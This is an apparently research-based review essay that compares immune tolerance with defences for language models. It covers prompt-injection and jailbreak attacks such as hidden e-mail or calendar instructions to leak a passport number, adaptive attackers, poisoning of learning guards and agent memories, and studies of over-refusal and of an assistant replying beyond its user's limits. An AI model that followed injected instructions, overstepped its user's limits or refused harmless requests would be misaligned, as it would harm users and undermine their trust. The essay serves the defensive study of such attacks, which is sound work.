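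The University of Chicago's *"Peacekeeper" cells play important role in preventing autoimmune disease* (2025) describes a mouse experiment in which Pete Savage, David Klawon and colleagues removed only the Tregs that recognise one peptide from the prostate. The mice stayed healthy, evidently because other Tregs provided enough bystander suppression. But when the researchers infected the mice with a bacterium that carried the same peptide, T cells attacked the prostate and the remaining Tregs couldn't stop them. The T cells controlled the bacterium just as well as before, so the missing Tregs had been suppressing the harmful response without weakening the useful one.

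Bai and colleagues hypothesize that, in general, bystander suppression is enough when T cells receive a weak signal, antigen-specific suppression matters more as the signal gets stronger, and a very strong signal overwhelms both. Even in the prostate experiment, they only presume that the bacterium delivered more of the peptide than the body does. They also mention that mice unable to produce Tregs against insulin developed diabetes without any such infection, which is awkward for the hypothesis.

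The same distinction is useful for guards. Suppose the library's guard gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.5. A question about suspense scores 0.55. A novelist's request for help hiding the murderer's identity until the last chapter scores 0.95 because it shares so many words with jailbreaks. Raising the threshold to 0.6 releases the first message and misses only those attacks that score between 0.5 and 0.6. Raising it above 0.95 would release the second message too, but the guard would then miss most attacks. An exception for questions about the user's own manuscript would release the novelist's request without making the guard less sensitive to anything else.

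Lowering sensitivity for all requests is easier than adding exceptions, and it helps with harmless requests that nobody foresaw. An exception requires someone to notice a particular kind of false alarm first, and attackers can imitate the requests it allows. A sensible design would probably raise the threshold slightly to prevent weak false alarms and add exceptions for strong ones.

Weng and colleagues' AgentAntibody, which defends agents against prompt injection, makes exceptions of this kind. Each stored "antibody" describes what an injected instruction wants, how it tries to persuade the agent and how it affects the user's task. The system scores a new instruction from 0 to 1 on each of these and computes

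confidence = (average of the three scores) × G.

G is 0 if any of the antibody's exclusions applies. Otherwise, G is the share of the antibody's listed warning signs that are present. The antibody responds if the confidence reaches that antibody's threshold.

Suppose someone e-mails the library's agent and asks it to forward an internal report. The three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three of four warning signs are present, so the confidence is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The antibody's threshold is 0.5, so it blocks the request. If the librarian reports a false alarm because the sender works at a partner library, the system can narrow the antibody's description, raise its threshold or add an exclusion for partner libraries. With the exclusion, similar requests from partners score 0, while the same request from a stranger still scores 0.6. Before saving the change, the system replays the reported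 case to check that the request is no longer blocked.

AgentAntibody is inspired by immunology, but the restraint is part of each antibody's record rather than a separate component. Weng and colleagues report an average of 81.1% on a combined measure of security and completed tasks, compared with 36.6% for the strongest existing defence. This large gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the exceptions contribute.

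### A spam filter with regulatory cells

Researchers have tested software modelled directly on Tregs, but long before large language models and for a different purpose. Abi-Haidar and Rocha (2008), in *Adaptive Spam Detection Inspired by a Cross-Regulation Model of Immune Dynamics*, built a spam filter in which words play the part of antigens. Each word has its own population of effector cells, E, and regulatory cells, R. When an e-mail arrives, the program takes up to 50 of its words, lets their cells bind at random places in a row and looks at neighbouring pairs. Effector cells multiply if they have no regulatory neighbour. If an effector cell and a regulatory cell are side by side, only the regulatory cell multiplies. Each word then gets the score

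(R − E) ÷ √(R² + E²),

and the e-mail counts as spam if the total is zero or less.

A word that first appears after training starts with six effector cells and five regulatory cells, which gives it a slightly suspicious score of −0.13. A word first seen in legitimate training mail starts with six effector cells and twelve regulatory cells, for a score of 0.45. Before any cells multiply, three of these familiar words are just enough to outweigh ten new ones. The familiar words' regulatory cells also stop the new words' effector cells from multiplying, a kind of bystander suppression that keeps new words from becoming more suspicious when they appear alongside familiar ones.

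Abi-Haidar and Rocha tested the filter on six mailboxes from employees of the energy company Enron, with spam added from other collections. They compared it with naive Bayes, a standard filter that combines the probabilities of individual words. They used the F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged mail that is spam) with the share of spam caught. The immune filter scored 0.90 and naive Bayes 0.92, a small but statistically significant difference. The immune filter did better when 30% of the mail was spam (0.91 against 0.86). However, the researchers had adjusted its starting numbers to get the best results on the same six mailboxes.

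Even with regulatory cells, the filter was more aggressive than naive Bayes in a longer test on the first mailbox. It flagged 6.7% of legitimate e-mails, compared with 1.55% for naive Bayes, but missed only 4.1% of spam, compared with 13.0%. The main comparison doesn't include a version of the filter without regulatory cells, which would be the best way to find out what they add. A follow-up, *Collective Classification of Textual Documents by Guided Self-Organization in T-Cell Cross-Regulation Dynamics* (2011), applied the model to classifying documents.

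Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a guard for a language model. Banu's damped confidence is the closest in name, but it doesn't restrain a guard.

### A quarantine that flagged nearly everything

A more recent experiment shows how badly an unrestrained defence can fail. Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and corrupted 5% of the images by inverting black and white and mislabelling them. They then tried several "immune-like" quarantines to keep those images out of training.

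With a confidence threshold of 0.1, the quarantine caught none of the sabotaged images. At 0.2 and above, it caught all of them, but only about 4.7% of the images it flagged were sabotaged. About 5% of all the images were sabotaged, so it was flagging almost everything. The network had little left to learn from and misclassified about 90% of the test digits. In a separate comparison, a version that reduced the weight of suspicious images flagged every one of them.

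The researchers then let the threshold change with the share of images recently flagged. This is negative feedback, so it resembles Treg control more than a fixed threshold does. The quarantine flagged about 10–15% of images and caught 60–70% of the sabotaged ones, and more than a fifth of the images it flagged were sabotaged. The published steps seem to contain a slip. They raise the threshold when the quarantine flags too many images, but the quarantine flags images below the threshold, so raising it would make the quarantine flag even more.

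Even if the feedback runs in the right direction, it responds to the number of alarms, not whether they are false. If 30% of the images were sabotaged, a quarantine that kept its alarms below 15% of images would let at least half of the sabotaged ones through. In Marsland and colleagues' model, suppression is tied to particular antigens, so a rise in one kind of alarm needn't lower sensitivity to the others.

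Alavi and colleagues got their best result with a method that borrowed much less from biology. They added an eleventh category, "reject", to the ten digits and trained the network to put sabotaged images there. It rejected 4.87% of the images, including every sabotaged one and no normal ones. But the network was trained on the same kind of sabotage used in the test, and an inverted digit is very easy to recognise. A network with no defence classified 98.57% of digits correctly in this comparison, so the sabotage did little damage anyway.

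### Two-stage guards

The best-tested restraint on a language model's guard is unrelated to immunology. Anthropic trains guards called Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what is forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the latest version, which protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

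The first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity as it writes. It adds almost no cost because the model has already computed that activity. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × separate classifier.

Anthropic tested this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate on this traffic was at most 0.05%.

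Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The exchange classifier is a single guard that reads the answer together with the prompt, and "vulnerabilities" are serious jailbreaks that hired testers found:

| Design | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
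| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's 2025 system. In the table, the exchange classifier alone had a refusal rate of only 0.038%, so the second stage seems to explain little of that fall. The main benefit of using two stages was a large reduction in compute. The final system also looks the hardest to break, but testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate of serious vulnerabilities could easily be several times higher.

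The experiments are also relevant to the problem of shared mistakes. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers did, although the probe adds very little computation. This is good evidence that a second check should use different information from the first, in this case the model's internal activity instead of the text. But the evidence is about missed attacks, and the probe and classifier might still share false alarms. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a low average refusal rate could hide a higher one for scientists.

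*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models. A probe that uses little compute decides the clear cases, and a language model judges those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. The paper also reports false alarms separately for harmless inputs that resemble attacks.

Both systems are closer to a T cell's second signal than to Tregs. In Anthropic's system, the first stage can't refuse anything by itself. The second stage doesn't make the first less sensitive after a run of false alarms, which a Treg might do.

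### Teaching a model which lookalikes are harmless

Over-refusal by the model itself needs a different remedy, because there is no separate guard to restrain. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace it to the examples used in safety training. Suppose the library trains its chatbot to refuse "I'm writing a review of this novel, so tell me who the murderer is". Only the second half is forbidden, but the chatbot may also learn to refuse people writing reviews. Xue and colleagues call such harmless wording a refusal trigger.

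Their remedy is to have a language model remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. They then train the chatbot to answer the harmless versions. The table shows results for a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse very little:

| | Before safety training | With about 22,000 general harmless examples | With 248 matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless lookalikes (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
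| Refused school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Complied with harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A few hundred matched examples reduced refusals of the lookalikes far more than thousands of general ones did, but the model still refused most lookalikes and complied with almost six times as many harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. The comparison with general examples is also weak, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has clearly had poor safety training. Xue and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, detect refusals by looking for stock phrases.

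Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the same problem mathematically. When developers train a model to refuse a harmful request x, the chance that it refuses another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests depend on its weights. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and that ordinary safety training didn't lower it.

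They therefore add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal activity for the two groups at a middle layer. On Llama 3 8B, the share of OR-Bench lookalikes that the model answered rose from 59% to 85%, while the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell only from 93% to 91%. The model also lost some general ability, with its score on one set of difficult science questions falling from 56% to 51%. The safety tests used fixed collections of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about how the model would handle an attacker who disguises a request as one of the lookalikes.

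The two papers seem to disagree about whether adding harmless lookalikes to safety training helps. Lu and colleagues added 250 of them without changing Llama 3's score on OR-Bench. But those lookalikes came from a general collection, while Xue and colleagues made theirs from the harmful training requests. In another test by Xue and colleagues, rewriting the lookalikes to be less similar to the harmful requests raised refusals of ordinary user questions from 21% to 60%. How closely the lookalikes match the harmful requests therefore seems to matter a great deal.

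This resembles the prostate experiment, where only Tregs that matched the dangerous T cells could restrain them under pressure. Savage calls such Tregs a "doppelganger" population. But the likeness is a coincidence, since neither paper draws on immunology. Both methods also resemble the thymus more than Tregs in that they change the model before anyone uses it.

### Correcting an action instead of blocking it

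A guard can also make each false alarm less disruptive by making a small correction instead of refusing, and it doesn't have to let any attacks through to do this. If a refusal annoys users ten times as much as a small correction does, 9,999 unnecessary corrections are about as bad as 1,000 unnecessary refusals.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Refusal to Recovery*, which draws on control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft within safe limits. They argue that refusing to act isn't always safe. An AI system driving a car on a motorway, for example, can't just stop making decisions. Their guardrail monitors an agent's actions, predicts whether they will lead to harm later and replaces risky ones with safe ones. They train it by reinforcement learning, and it can work with different AI models. In simulated driving and online commerce,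 it reliably kept agents from crashing or going bankrupt while they still performed their tasks well.

Weng and colleagues' antibodies can respond in a similar way, by removing a suspicious passage, restricting one action, revising the agent's plan or asking the user to confirm. If the library's agent reads an online review with a hidden instruction, it can delete the instruction and still summarise the review. In the forwarding example, one question to the librarian about the partner library would have avoided the false alarm.

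Correction is harder when the output is an answer rather than an action. A car loses little by slowing down, even if the danger isn't real. When the library's chatbot gets a suspicious question about a novel, it could discuss the plot up to the last chapter, which would satisfy most readers. But for some requests the harmful information is the whole answer, so a corrected version would be much the same as a refusal.

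## Do these defences hold against an attacker who adapts to them?

Most defences don't hold against an attacker who adapts to them, although some that keep learning have held up better than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

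A fixed set of attacks records what worked against some earlier model. It can't show what happens when an attacker fails and tries something else. Suppose each attempt to get the library's chatbot to reveal an ending has a 2% chance of working. A fixed test will measure an attack success rate of about 2%, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

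### Google's two tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran both kinds of test on the same model. The developers trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections that had fooled earlier versions, each paired with a response that ignored the hidden instruction. They then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

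Next, they let three automated attacks work on Gemini 2.5 directly. Each hid an instruction in an e-mail or a calendar event to make Gemini send out the user's passport number. These are the success rates:

| Attack | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
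| Beam Search (random text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, so the training helped, but much less than the fixed test suggested. It nearly stopped the attack that used random text but did far less against ordinary language. The training examples included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP still worked so well on the calendar.

Shi and colleagues argue for several layers of defence, because each one makes an attack harder. After the untrusted material, they added a warning not to reveal private information. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time in the calendar test on Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and 6.2% of the time on Gemini 2.5 with both the warning and the training. But the warning could also stop users from deliberately sharing their own information, and Shi and colleagues expect it to do worse against attacks that take several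 steps.

### Defences that learn while under attack

Gemini's training ended before the attacks began. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system, SED, that keeps learning during attacks. After each task, a judge looks for harm. If an attack succeeded, SED writes a policy describing the warning signs and the right response. For later requests, it adds the most relevant policies to the model's instructions.

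The researchers used two automated attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the model's replies. The table compares SED with the best of four other defences, none of which learned during the test:

| Attack and target model | No defence | Best fixed defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| X-Teaming, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
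| AutoDAN-Turbo, GLM-5.2 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| X-Teaming, GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Kimi K3 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| X-Teaming, Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED did best every time. Its advantage was large on DeepSeek, the source of the paper's headline figures, but only two or three percentage points on Kimi K3.

SED's memory seems to cause much of the improvement, which was less clear for MAAG, the guard with a bank of hidden states. On DeepSeek, recalling past attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 42%. Turning those attacks into policies lowered it to 28%, and grouping related policies under general ones lowered it to 18%. In a separate test on GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues froze the memory after 100 harmful requests. X-Teaming's cumulative success rate was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% with a memory that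 kept learning, so most of the protection came from what SED had already learned.

Attackers also needed more attempts against SED. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo broke the undefended model on 98 of them, after a median of three attempts. With SED it succeeded on ten, after a median of 11.5 attempts. This supports the defenders' argument that learning makes attacks take more effort, although a dozen automated attempts still take little. Both attacks responded to the model's replies, but neither was designed to exploit the memory.

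Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker more help when testing *CAITLYN*, a defence that writes new detection rules after prompt injections get past it. The attacker could read four of these rules and had five tries at rewriting each of 113 blocked injections, learning each time only whether the new version got through. In 50 cases, a rule matched a part of the injection that the attacker couldn't change without changing the attack's target, much as an antibody can bind a part of a virus that can't mutate. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through.

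CAITLYN then updated its rules and caught all 38 attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. For the library's 10,000 monthly questions, that would mean 200 false alarms a month instead of 40. Liang and colleagues call this increase minimal, but it comes from a single update, and a persistent attacker would force many. The 38 attacks were also repeats by then, so catching them doesn't show that CAITLYN would catch new ones. In another experiment, learning from some examples of each kind of attack raised detection of other examples only from 16% to 30%.

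An update helps more the sooner it arrives. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that the guard's developers now respond to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work. A jailbreak therefore stops working much sooner, but an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can still get it before the update.

### Poisoning a defence that learns

If a defence learns from its inputs, attackers can poison it with inputs that make it admit their later attacks or block harmless users.

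Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse the first kind for a simple detector of a type researchers had used to find network intrusions. The detector averages the traffic it has accepted and flags anything farther than a distance r from that average. An attacker can send messages just close enough to be accepted, each of which moves the average slightly toward the real attack, until the attack itself falls within r.

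Let n be the number of messages in the average at the start, and let D be how far the attack lies outside the boundary, measured in multiples of r. The number of messages the attacker needs is at least

n × (e^D − 1) if the detector remembers everything, or
n × D if it drops an old message, or an average one, for each new message.

These are the results for n = 1,000:

| Distance outside the boundary, D | Detector remembers everything | Detector forgets |
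|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data lets a defence keep up with changes in normal traffic, but makes it much easier to poison if the attack starts far outside the boundary of what it accepts as normal. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on real web traffic, however, 20 kinds of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 outside that boundary, where forgetting makes little difference.

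Both formulas assume that the attacker sends all of the new traffic. If the attacker sends only a share ν, harmless messages keep pulling the average back, and on average it can't move farther than

D = ν ÷ (1 − ν),

however long the attack goes on. With 5% of the traffic, the limit is about 0.05. The 20 attacks needed between 5.5% and 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated one that should have needed 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

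On a busy website, few attackers could send that much traffic, which protects a defence that learns from all of its traffic. But a memory of past jailbreaks learns mainly from attackers, who could supply most or all of its attack examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates this risk for the method of Peng and colleagues, which trains a guard on imitations of each new jailbreak and can copy the poison into those imitations. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the guard flagged up to 100% of harmless inputs from a targeted group, such as inputs about law or inputs that named a particular company. An untargeted version made it flag up to 88% of harmless inputs in general. In the library, a poisoned guard might refuse every question that mentions one publisher.

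This harms people who have done nothing wrong, and the attacker doesn't need to get a forbidden answer. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes it as a denial-of-service attack, which stops legitimate users from using a system.

Theoretical work on other learners suggests that an attacker doesn't need much foresight either. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attackers did significantly better if they accounted for the data arriving in sequence. In *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), attackers who planned only one step ahead could do as well as those who knew all the data to come. The paper also predicts that the accuracy of a model learning from very large batches drops abruptly once the attack passes a certain strength.

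### Can a defence protect its own memory?

Kloft and Laskov suggest keeping new data in quarantine, for example for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate how learning from it would affect false alarms. If the false-alarm rate goes above a limit, which could reasonably be 0.5% in their tests, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier version. This should catch poison that makes a guard block everyone. But if questions about one publisher make up 0.1% of the library's traffic, blocking all of them raises the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. To catch this, the operator would have to check false alarms for each group of users or topics separately.

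Checking what a record says before storing it helps, but not enough. In tests on ten AI agents reported in *MemPoison* (2026), false records in memory steered between 55% and 67% of responses towards what the attacker wanted. Cleaning the memory reduced this to 27% overall, but only to 37% at the hardest level. The agents used their memories for ordinary tasks, so the figures may not apply to guards that use memory to recognise attacks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that some of the highest published success rates, above 95% for getting false records into a memory, come largely from idealised conditions.

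*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) adds checks at later stages. One gate rejects or quarantines suspicious records before an agent stores them, and others check records when the agent retrieves them, adds them to a shared memory or passes them to another agent. A record that looked suspicious at first can stay restricted throughout. When the memory reloads, however, the current software resets the trust scores of the agents that supplied the records to a default, which erases any earlier reductions.

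Provenance labels, like those in Banu's Operon, record where information came from, regardless of its content. An agent can accidentally lose that record when it rewrites the information. If the library's agent saves a summary of a web page, the summary looks like the agent's own work, even if it repeats a false claim from the page. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and proposes permanently tying a record's authority to its true origin. *MemLineage* (2026) does something similar with signed trust labels and a history of which records each new one came from.

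Labelling stored information by its source works well for facts and instructions, because an agent can refuse to act on anything from an untrusted source. It works less well for a memory of attacks, because real jailbreaks and decoys meant to poison the guard both come from untrusted users and so get the same label.

Provenance is still useful for undoing the damage. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that links every learned skill to the records behind it. If someone deletes a record, the system withdraws the skills that depend on it until they are repaired. A guard with a memory bank or written rules could do the same. A guard that has learned through retraining is harder to correct. Its developers would probably have to restore an earlier version and lose whatever it had learned since.

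Liang and colleagues rely on people for the riskiest step, accepting rules from other organisations. CAITLYN doesn't share rules by default, and a shared rule takes effect only after it passes local tests, an automated review and an expert's inspection. The team tested evasion but only reasoned about poisoning, so nobody knows how many bad rules these checks would stop.

The safeguards also conflict with fast updates, the defenders' best answer to evasion. Updating quickly gives attackers less time to use a new trick, but it also leaves less time to check whether the defence is learning something false. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found a similar conflict in agents, where freely storing and retrieving records improved performance on long tasks but made poisoning easier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a sensible compromise, in which people confirm each new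 threat before the guard learns from it. Each update takes about two hours of human work.

### Tumours and parasites that recruit Tregs

A guard that correctly recognises an attack can still fail if the attacker gets another component to suppress the alarm. Tumours and parasites do this by exploiting regulatory T cells (Tregs), which suppress immune responses.

The fluid and tissue of ovarian tumours contain a lot of CCL22, a signalling protein that attracts cells with the CCR4 receptor, including Tregs. *Regulation of regulatory T cells in cancer* describes a laboratory experiment in which Tregs moved towards tumour fluid, but not after researchers added an antibody that blocks CCL22. Blocking CCL22 in living animals also reduced the number of human Tregs that reached ovarian tumours, according to *Expanding Roles for CD4 T Cells and Their Subpopulations in Tumor Immunity*. *Regulatory T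 Cells in Human Ovarian Cancer* reports that mice rejected their tumours when researchers removed their Tregs.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the link between high CCL22 in ovarian or breast tumours and earlier death, which could have other causes. That link also doesn't hold for every cancer. *The CCL17/CCL22–CCR4 Axis in Pain Pathogenesis* cites a study of cancers of the tongue and floor of the mouth in which 70% of patients with high CCL22 survived for five years, compared with 42% of the others. CCL22 may attract a different kind of T cell in those cancers.

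*Heligmosomoides polygyrus*, a parasitic worm of mice, secretes a protein that mimics TGF-β by binding to its receptors. TGF-β is one of the signals that turn ordinary T cells into Tregs. *A structurally distinct TGF-β mimic from an intestinal helminth parasite* reports that the worm's protein produces Tregs from both mouse and human cells, although it does not belong to the TGF-β family. The worm needs the extra Tregs to survive in its host, according to *TGM6 is a helminth secretory product that mimics TGF-β binding to TGFBR2*.

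But the host can benefit too. White, McManus and Maizels (2020) point out in *Regulatory T‐cells in helminth infection* that Tregs also prevent some of the tissue damage that worm infections cause. *Host–Parasite Interactions Promote Disease Tolerance to Intestinal Helminth Infection* reports that expanding the Treg population protected the gut in mice infected with another worm. Tolerating a worm may sometimes do less harm than fighting it. Tolerance rarely has a similar benefit in a guard, because letting through a request for help with a weapon doesn't protect anyone.

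Nobody appears to have tested this kind of attack on a language model's guard, but some existing designs look vulnerable. Alavi and colleagues' quarantine is meant to become less sensitive when it flags too many images, so an attacker could weaken it by sending harmless images that look suspicious. A human operator can react the same way, and Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send so much junk that the operator turns the detector off. AgentAntibody's exception for partner libraries is safe only if the system can verify who the partners are. A second check that wrongly releases 5% of attacks on average would release far more if attackers learned which ones get through.

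Developers could limit the damage by making each exception depend on something hard to fake, such as a verified account, and by allowing no exceptions for the most dangerous requests. They could also keep the restraint specific to one kind of request.

### Can a guard notice that someone is probing it?

Defenders also reply that an attacker has to experiment, and that the operator can see the experiments. TAP used 2,160 queries to develop its calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, and an operator would almost certainly notice that many if they all came from one account.

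CAITLYN's attacker, however, needed at most five tries per injection. Attackers can also practise on another system. In eight of the 24 comparisons Shi and colleagues made on Gemini 2.0, attacks worked better against the defence when they had been developed without it.

There is little direct evidence on how well monitoring works. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests whether a change in a guard's scores can reveal that attacks have begun. When the researchers added real jailbreaks partway through a stream of prompts, the monitor could detect the change. It couldn't reliably detect a set of 22 attacks optimised against one guard, because that guard gave them the same low scores as safe prompts. Some guards of other designs did react to them, a good reason to monitor more than one. But the study tests detection of the start of a wave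 of attacks, which is easier to notice than one careful person testing a guard's limits.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of an immune-style defence would let the attacker know how the defence works, as security researchers normally assume, and would include skilled people as well as automated attacks. It should report how success grows with the number of attempts, and include attacks developed on other systems. The attacks also need to target whatever is special about the defence, which didn't happen with the breeding step in RAILS. Beyond that, it would measure several things:

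- What learning adds. *Membrane* uses a good procedure, in which the guard judges each input before it can learn from it and no harmful request appears twice. The same guard with a frozen memory, and with no memory, would provide the comparison. Some kinds of attack should appear only at the end, to separate new tricks from variants of old ones.
- What restraint adds. The test would run with the regulatory component on and off, and count both the false alarms it removes and the real attacks it releases. Attackers should then try to make it release more.
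- How the defence copes with poison. Testers would corrupt a known share of what it learns from, such as 1%, and record how many attacks it then admits, which harmless users it blocks and how long it takes to recover.
- How false alarms build up over many updates, overall and for each kind of harmless request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) points out that the behaviour of harmless users changes as well, so the harmless inputs need to be recent.

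The test must also be large, because showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent harmless trials with no false alarms, and more if any occur.

Finally, testers should repeat all their tests when the underlying model changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even small updates to a model can silently break safety classifiers that depend on its internal representations. A memory bank of hidden states, like MAAG's, could fail in the same way, and the guard's confidence scores might not reveal the failure.

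## Where does the comparison with the immune system fail?

The comparison is weakest on the distinction between what belongs to the body and what doesn't. A fragment of influenza virus is foreign in anybody's lungs, but a message to an AI system has no such fixed status. In an example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), an e-mail asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The same words can be useful information if the claim is true and an attack if someone made it up.

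Negative selection and regulatory T cells (Tregs) both rely on a set of molecules that stays much the same for life. The genome fixes most of this set, so the thymus can expose young T cells to a sample of it. Developers can collect harmless messages too, but these are much less useful if the same messages can later be used as attacks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work e-mails to an AI assistant that can send replies. The e-mails in each pair differ in one clause: one claims that company policy already authorises the assistant to reply, and the other says only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two guards made by Meta scored each e-mail for signs of attack. When one e-mail of each kind was picked at random, the guards gave the higher score to the claim of authority 43% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test almost guarantees scores near chance,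 because nothing in an e-mail reveals what the user has authorised, but a guard that reads only incoming messages has the same problem in practice.

The assistant did badly even though it had the user's instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary, it should never have replied, but Llama 3.3 replied to 54% of the e-mails that claimed authority and 50% of those that didn't. Claiming authority therefore made little difference, and the main failure was that the model ignored the user's limits.

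Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. If true and false claims look identical to the agent and it acts on a share a of them, then a share a of the attacks succeed, and the agent wrongly refuses a share 1 − a of the honest requests. The two error rates add up to 100% for any a, so neither a memory of past attacks nor a component that restrains the guard can reduce the total.

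More evidence can reduce it. Provenance labels like those in Banu's Operon supply some evidence, but they don't show whether a request is harmful, and in a jailbreak the user writes the request. An agent that ignores all outside material will also ignore a genuine approval from the department head. The agent could ask the department head directly, though this would cause some delay. Even then, the agent has to keep track of what each person approved. When one message contained several requests, permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests.

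The immune system also needs more than a simple test of self against non-self. It tolerates food and gut bacteria, and a T cell needs a second signal as well as a matching antigen to activate. The objection therefore applies less strongly to a guard that uses context than to one that only recognises patterns. But an attacker can invent context that makes a request look proper, while a virus that damages tissue can hardly avoid leaving evidence of the damage.

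### Attackers who plan

Mutations in a pathogen arise whether or not they help it, and selection keeps the ones that do. Suppose that getting past a defence takes three mutations, none of which helps alone, and that each occurs in one copy in 100,000. All three will occur together in about one copy in 10¹⁵. An attacker who understands an AI model's defence can make three such changes together at the first attempt.

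In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a fixed set of attacks on an e-mail assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that planned how to make each request look legitimate succeeded 96.7% of the time.

The body holds off attackers that evolve much faster than it does. A blogger who admits to knowing little immunology suggests, in Fruit of Preterition's *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, that the body can do this because it has far greater resources and each microbe is comparatively simple. If that is right, the immune system's success offers little encouragement to AI developers, because their attackers are people and other AI systems. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, point out that new jailbreaks are much easier to make than new defences. Bloggers maintain lists of working jailbreaks, and one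 stock phrase worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

Attackers can also practise in private, as Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues point out in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, a comparison of immunity and computer security. They suggest that the body partly offsets this advantage because its lymphocytes multiply and compete during an infection. A guard that learns while attacks continue does something similar.

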